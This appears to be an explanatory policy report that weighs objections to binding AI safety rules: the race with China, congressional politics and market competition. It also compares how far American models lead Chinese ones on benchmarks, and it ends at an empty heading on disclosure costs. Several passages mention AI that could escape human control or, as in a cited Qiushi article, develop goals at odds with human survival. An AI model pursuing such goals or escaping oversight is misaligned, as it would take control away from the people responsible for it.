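# Objections to binding AI rules from China, US politics and market competition, and the replies to them

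## What are the three objections, and what are they raised against?

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) hours before the signing ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). The order offered "a voluntary framework" for sharing new models with the government before release (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*, 2026) and would not have required companies to do anything. Trump signed a slimmer version twelve days later.

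Opponents of laws to regulate advanced AI argue that China will not accept the same limits and will overtake the United States. They usually add that American politicians will not pass such rules, and that any company that slows down will lose out to its competitors. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on the proposal. They apply very differently to a law that makes a company publish its test results than to one that makes it stop work.

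### Models, compute and weights

The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the few companies that train them, called frontier developers. Training means running a model through huge quantities of data on specialised chips while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Models have become more capable as training compute has grown, and Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports the "scaling laws" linking the two. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he appears on several sides of this debate.

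Lawmakers can also measure compute. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the government order an AI system shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

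Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download and run these open-weight models. Nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model, so a rule that applies only after release comes too late. Chinese models also reach American offices as open weights, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

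Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Politicians don't always use the terms this way. In September 2026 Trump suggested renaming AI itself "super intelligence". Scripps News distinguished this usage from the researchers' term in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence, but their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition that would also cover AGI.

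### Five kinds of proposal

A rule is binding when a law or treaty imposes it and breaking it carries a penalty. The Kill Switch Act would qualify, with fines of up to $2 million a day and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The order Trump signed in June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not qualify, and it expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

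The mildest binding rules are disclosure rules, which require AI companies to publish safety plans and test results or to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 is one, and Amodei lists similar laws in New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported.

An audit rule goes further by requiring the developer to let independent outsiders check its claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require such audits of the largest developers. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce the much stronger power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

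Pre-release approval keeps a model off the market until a public authority allows it. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a covered model. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. China already has a rule of this kind for generative AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes tests in which a model must give officially "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of a set of sensitive questions.

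A coordinated slowdown is an agreed reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei (2026) called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. Outlook India summarised his plan in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It starts by placing outside evaluators in the companies, moves on to common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and ends with the hardest part, coordination with authoritarian governments. Such a slowdown is a binding rule only if a law or treaty backs it.

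A moratorium forbids building AI above a set capability or scale, for a period or until conditions are met. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

The largest jump on this scale is from pre-release approval to a slowdown. Pre-release approval lets a developer keep training its next model while auditors or officials examine the finished one, whereas a slowdown or moratorium restricts training itself. Elon Musk made the same distinction in his reply to Amodei's essay, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

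### The China objection

In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. The rule slows American developers.
2. Nothing slows Chinese developers to match.
3. The time lost is enough for China to take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.
5. So the United States should not adopt the rule.

People who make the argument often leave out the third step, which the conclusion depends on. A rule that delays work by two weeks does not change who is ahead if the lead is several months. An objector can answer that a narrower lead is itself a loss, but then has to say how large the loss is and weigh it against what the rule prevents.

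People who believe AI is dangerous can also make this argument. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears a version of it from people who talk about AI safety. They say that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does too, and that China won't.

For such people the objection depends entirely on the fourth premise, since they have already conceded that the harm on the other side may be enormous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given an extreme version of that premise. As Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, paraphrased him to Thompson, a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the United States in permanent subservience. Anthropic argues more moderately that democracies must lead because the leading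 countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* likewise ties setting global standards to having the largest AI ecosystem, and adds economic and security benefits. Losing influence over technical standards would be less bad than permanent subservience. It might outweigh a small safety benefit, but it could hardly justify accepting a serious risk of losing control of AI.

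How well the premises hold also depends on how strict the proposal is. A disclosure rule takes staff time but doesn't stop any training runs, so the first premise is weak when applied to it, and the third is even weaker. The American AI Security Act could delay a release by about two months, or longer if the agency demanded changes. A moratorium that bound only American companies would fully satisfy the first premise.

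A moratorium by treaty would bind China too, so the second premise, as written, does not hold for it. The objector has to claim instead that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and even the campaign group Pause AI asks primarily for an international treaty that China would sign. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop American developers first and instruct the government to seek agreements abroad, so the objection applies to it until those agreements exist.

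### The US politics objection

Here the merits of a rule hardly matter:

1. A federal rule needs a majority in the House, usually sixty votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. It must then survive in court.
2. No rule strong enough to matter will clear all of these hurdles.
3. A failed campaign makes nobody safer, and the same effort would have achieved something elsewhere.
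4. So effort spent on binding rules is wasted.

Most bills need sixty votes in the Senate because a minority can otherwise block them with a filibuster. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but their 56 Senate seats leave them four votes short of sixty and eleven short of overriding a veto, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates, as Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes. The courts are another obstacle. When Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

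Amodei has also said that a law might come too late even if Congress had the votes to pass it. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something he compares to a country of geniuses.

The second premise needs the words "strong enough to matter", because without them California's SB 53, a binding rule that passed, is a counterexample. The objection can therefore apply only to federal law or to rules stricter than disclosure, and even there the odds of passage differ from bill to bill. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the proposed ban faced "long odds" in Congress at the time.

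The third premise is also open to dispute. Amodei defends the early campaigns for disclosure laws partly because he thinks they prepared the way for a faster reaction later. If he is right, counting the laws passed understates what a campaign achieves.

### The market objection

This one starts from a single company that tries to be careful:

1. Safety measures cost a company money, time or product features.
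2. Customers, staff and investors move to rivals that do not bear the cost.
3. The careful company drops its precautions or falls behind the frontier.
4. Its rivals build the dangerous models anyway.
5. So restraint removes the careful company and leaves the danger.

Amodei concedes much of this when he writes of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), a critic who agrees with him on little else, makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calling unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst outcomes.

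The situation is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by acting alone, though all would do better by acting together. Company leaders say they are in one. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. These statements commit them to little, because the condition may never be met. But both leaders point to what rivals would do, the same obstacle the objection is based on.

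Amodei hopes to make the second premise false by getting companies to compete on safety. Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Either caution has hurt Anthropic less than the objection predicts, or Anthropic has been less cautious than it claims.

The market objection is weaker against a law. If every American developer must pay for the same audit, none of them gains by skipping it, so the second premise no longer holds at home. Karpf's remedy relies on this, since regulation changes what the market rewards. The objection is therefore strongest against voluntary pledges and a slowdown that no law requires. Taken by itself, it is a reason to want binding rules. It has force against a law only where the law doesn't cover some competitors, or where companies can press the government to weaken the law.

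### How the objections work together

The China objection is that a rule would do harm. The politics objection is a forecast that the rule will never be enacted, which even its supporters can believe. The market objection concerns whether a company can maintain restraint after adopting it. Different evidence bears on each. Signing the FRONTIER Act into law would end the political argument about audits without resolving the China objection. Proof that audits delay developers by only a few days would weaken both the China and market objections but would not change the Senate vote count.

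In debate, though, an answer to one objection tends to raise another. If an advocate answers the market objection by proposing a law that binds every American developer, opponents point out that it does not bind Chinese developers, and the bill loses votes. A treaty would need Beijing's consent and, under the Constitution, a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Until a law or treaty passes, the only option left is voluntary restraint, which is the most vulnerable to competition.

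The link between competition with China and votes in Congress is the easiest to observe. Sheehan says that opponents of AI regulation constantly cite this competition, and that the argument helped block the first draft of Trump's order. Other factors may have contributed. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and PYMNTS cited reports that prominent technology leaders had questioned parts of the text. Trump's stated reason and the industry's interests both favored delay, so the episode does not show which was decisive.

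Supporters of regulation have largely accepted the same test. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) quotes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Obernolte promised his audit bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". That promise is somewhat plausible for an audit bill, but the sponsors of a moratorium would have to persuade the same colleagues either that China will stop too or that the lead is worth giving up.

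## Is the United States in a race with China, and who says so?

Thune and Obernolte both defended safety rules by promising that America would stay ahead of China. Both assumed that the two countries are racing. American politicians and companies have said so for nine years, but they have drawn very different conclusions from it.

### How the argument grew

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted increasing rhetoric about an "arms race". In American defense circles, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation into how the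 technology industry has used the idea of a race.

Companies soon used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A press photographer captured his notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to proposals to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology firms, cites this as an early example of a defense that became much more common.

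The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, cited the same fear when it asked the government to do more. In its 2021 report, the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the policy, had worked at the commission.

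After ChatGPT came out a month later, some of Biden's officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could ever reverse. Two essays spread this view in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. The same year, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

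Aschenbrenner also had a safety argument for racing. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, while one that is only just ahead would risk losing its lead by doing so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes the government wants to use its lead for safety and that China will do nothing while America builds superintelligence. The first assumption looks weak for an administration that has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want.

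Trump kept the idea of a race with China but dropped much of Biden's AI policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

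The race argument has led to opposite conclusions about chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the administration's decision in 2025 to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China angered many national security experts. The administration later allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not been racing consistently either.

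The two camps disagree because they define winning differently. If AGI is close and will decide the race, it makes sense to deny a rival chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In his view, the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, so selling chips abroad helps it win. Wanting to win the race doesn't necessarily mean favoring light regulation, either. In his 2021 order on competition, Biden held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, which meant stricter enforcement against large American companies.

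### What the companies' interest proves

There is plenty of evidence that companies use the race to resist rules. In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper opposing antitrust bills on national security grounds. Twelve former senior defense officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same case against a federal privacy bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

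Much of this comes from an article in Transformer, which draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The article and the paper share authors, so they should count as one body of evidence. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reached a similar conclusion separately and earlier. It describes the race as "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

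Politicians of both parties repeat the argument. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that framing AI as an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice domestic regulation.

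People with a stake in a claim can still be right. Nvidia makes money from selling chips to China, and its complaints about export controls might be correct. But a stake in the claim is a reason to give the testimony less weight. A defense contractor or an AI company would have reason to announce a race whether or not there was one, so we learn little from the announcement.

An episode from 2017 is more damaging because it involves a specific claim. According to the New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". The official's conclusion is a reason to doubt the claim, but it shows only that Altman didn't convince one person in a position to judge it, and it isn't evidence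 about China in 2026.

The idea of a race also came from outside the industry. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, attribute the "cold war" framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a security technology. Biden's senior aides told Axios reporters in private that they calculated every move to keep China from winning the race. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The paper does not read as industry promotion, since it says the industry's leaders include "at least two egomaniacs".

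The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded two of the institutions that shaped Biden's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises that same network, so the disclosure makes its criticism more believable, if anything.

### What is China aiming at?

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that China competes in AI, but he calls it a "dangerous fiction" that China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance. He describes this story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The reasoning, given in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones competing with each other.

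The best evidence for this view is the AI+ plan, which the State Council published in August 2025. It covers six areas, from scientific research to government services. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes a target of putting AI applications into 90 percent of large parts of the economy by 2030, and the Korean report *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (OhmyNews) gives an interim target of 70 percent by 2027. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reports that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) finds that officials are intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

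In a 2025 podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, considered whether China might be secretly pursuing a plan different from the one it has published. He argued that American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and that a government hoarding chips for one enormous AGI project would hardly tell local officials to spread AI through factories and hospitals. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power behind DeepSeek or any other company. The analyst Selina Xu added that either Nvidia or the intelligence agencies would notice chip smuggling on the necessary scale. Sheehan would not rule out a hidden data center "deep in a bunker in Western China", and nobody outside the two governments can. Such a project is therefore unlikely but not impossible, at least at the scale that American companies think AGI requires.

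Spending supports the same conclusion, but less clearly than it used to. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is not representative of China. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has arranged a $29.6 billion loan as it raises its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 percent higher than a year before. A large gap remains, because American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centers. Building data centers also doesn't show that a company is trying to build AGI, since serving users of existing products takes a lot of chips too. Daily use of ByteDance's Doubao, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), nearly tripled in the first half of 2026.

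The evidence on the other side comes mainly from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all stated AGI ambitions. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Thompson thinks experts are becoming less certain that China has other priorities. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for saying so. Chorzempa also said that these firms see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

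Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that these companies think runaway progress is still far off, because their chips are limited and their progress is slower, and that policymakers seem to agree. The Chinese scientists Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI has to interact with the physical world, so developing it would involve robots as well as software.

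The Chinese government's language has shifted a little. Its five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

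On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post also reports that Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

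The *Qiushi* article shows that the idea of a sudden leap in AI, which was behind the American race argument of 2023 and 2024, has reached the Party's own press. The article may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Officials in Washington came to believe in a sudden leap and then built a strategy to get there before China. Beijing could do the same, or it could conclude that nobody should make the leap. The article is therefore a reason to think a Chinese push for superintelligence is more possible than it was a year ago, but it is poor evidence that one has begun.

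On the whole, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the Chinese state, as far as outsiders can tell, but less right about Chinese companies. His thesis also weakens the China objection less than it first appears to, because a country can take the lead without racing for it. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones carried on at their usual pace, DeepSeek might reach the front without any national plan. The thesis does weaken the objection's fourth step, that a Chinese lead would be harmful, because the most frightening versions of that step assume a state that wants superintelligence in order to subjugate others. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would give a state that kind of advantage.

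### Four contests with one name

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Action Plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which it compares to racing to secure oil. The economic contest includes one race to sell AI and another to use it, and the race to AGI is separate. A safety rule would affect each of these races differently.

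Only a slowdown or a moratorium would directly limit the race to AGI, because the milder rules don't restrict training. Requiring approval before release could still slow the race a little by delaying the income that pays for the next model.

The United States and China are in a military AI race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to an Atlantic Council analyst in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A rule for commercial developers would affect the armed forces only to the extent that they depend on commercial models. Some do, since the contractor Palantir supplies language models to militaries, so a moratorium without a military exemption could affect them. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a different kind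 of limit in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this.

Chinese companies are already doing well in market share. In a week of October 2026, DeepSeek handled 35 percent of the tokens processed by the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, according to OhmyNews. Developers still spent more on American models. A two-month wait for approval would hurt a company competing for these customers, because they can buy from someone else in the meantime. But Chinese developers won this share while no federal law imposed such a wait on their American competitors, and while China made most of its own public-facing models pass government tests before release. Most of their share is therefore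 due to something other than regulation, probably price.

The fourth race is over adoption, which the AI+ plan is designed to win. Factories and hospitals mostly need existing models fitted to their work. Singer argued that a hospital might need months or years of development before AI could handle its medical workflows. He expected China to miss its targets because venture funding for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half. The delay he describes comes after a model is released, so rules on frontier training would hardly change it.

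Opponents of safety rules often move between these contests without saying so. They point to markets and adoption, where China is plainly competing hard, and then invoke the stakes of a race to AGI, which there is little evidence that the Chinese state has entered. China's success in selling cheap models is a reason to worry about American companies' profits, but it is very little help in judging whether a moratorium would leave the United States at the mercy of a superintelligent rival.

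### Can race talk make itself true?

Critics also argue that talking about a race helps to start one. On this account, American officials who believe that China is racing cut safety rules, restrict chips and keep research secret. Chinese officials see this and decide they must hurry, and their response confirms what the Americans feared. A 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), had already separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race.

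The Center for Humane Technology compares this to the "missile gap". In 1957 the American government's Gaither Report greatly overstated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and sped up the American nuclear build-up, but it later emerged that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles at the time. The comparison is a fair warning about acting on bad intelligence. The truth is harder to find out with AI, though, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

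When the US AI Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's escalating response as a "snowball effect". In 2025 China also began tracking the passports of DeepSeek's employees, as a government might do with its nuclear scientists.

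These examples show that American conduct affects China, but they don't isolate the effect of talking about a race. Washington also restricted chips at the same time, and the restrictions probably mattered more. The restrictions themselves have opposing effects. They give Beijing a reason to compete harder, but Chan names limited computing power as one reason Chinese companies think runaway progress is a long way off. Some of China's ambition also came before the American actions, since its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI was what alarmed the Americans.

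Talk of a race has not ruled out cooperation so far. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his word for AI, and said the country would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

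## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

A safety rule can put China ahead only if it delays American developers by more than their current lead. People disagree about how large that lead is. In September 2026, Trump said the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His former AI czar, David Sacks, had said in June that the lead was only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

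### How far ahead are the American models?

Researchers usually measure the lead by giving models from both countries the same tests and finding the American model that a Chinese one matches. If a Chinese model from June does as well as an American one from the previous December, the lead is six months. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes its results.

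Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) cites a figure from the report that gives the gap as a percentage difference in scores, not in months.

| Source | Period | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
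| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Business Today, quoting Stanford | March 2026 | Scores of the top models | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Import AI, quoting AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
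| CBS News, quoting Trump | September 2026 | Not stated | At least 12 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked level with American models about two months old. CAISI, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

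Developers can prepare for public tests, and many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a later Zhipu model. Private tests are therefore a better guide, even though the government running these ones has an interest in the result. DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

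CAISI combines its scores with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and compares the abilities with the models' release dates. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore more than ten times V4 Pro's, so a lag of eight months is a large gap in ability.

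Percentages make the lead look smaller because scores cannot rise above 100. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored between 96 and 100 percent on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, which left almost no room for a difference. The gap also depends on the benchmark. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Anthropic had released a stronger model.

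Stanford and Epoch disagree about whether China has ever caught up with the United States. Stanford's report says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. On Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. R1 scored 139, while OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored almost 143.

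Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones in 2026. It also finds that they have been 8 points behind, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Both figures can be right, because the frontier advances in jumps as new models are released. A Chinese model can match an American one from four months ago and still be far behind one that came out last week. For the same reason, the size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

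The AISI figure covers only hacking, so it is weak evidence about AI in general. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and then found one of four to seven months, so the Chinese models were catching up. But the newer figure comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the institute found a somewhat longer gap on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In a joint test reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to write an exploit, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, but the best American models did so about 20 times.

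All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unreleased models might justify Trump's figure of a year, but he gave no basis for it. For released models, the 2026 evidence fits a lead of about six to eight months, and a shorter one for some hacking skills. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents in Chinese translation.

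### What disclosure and audits would cost

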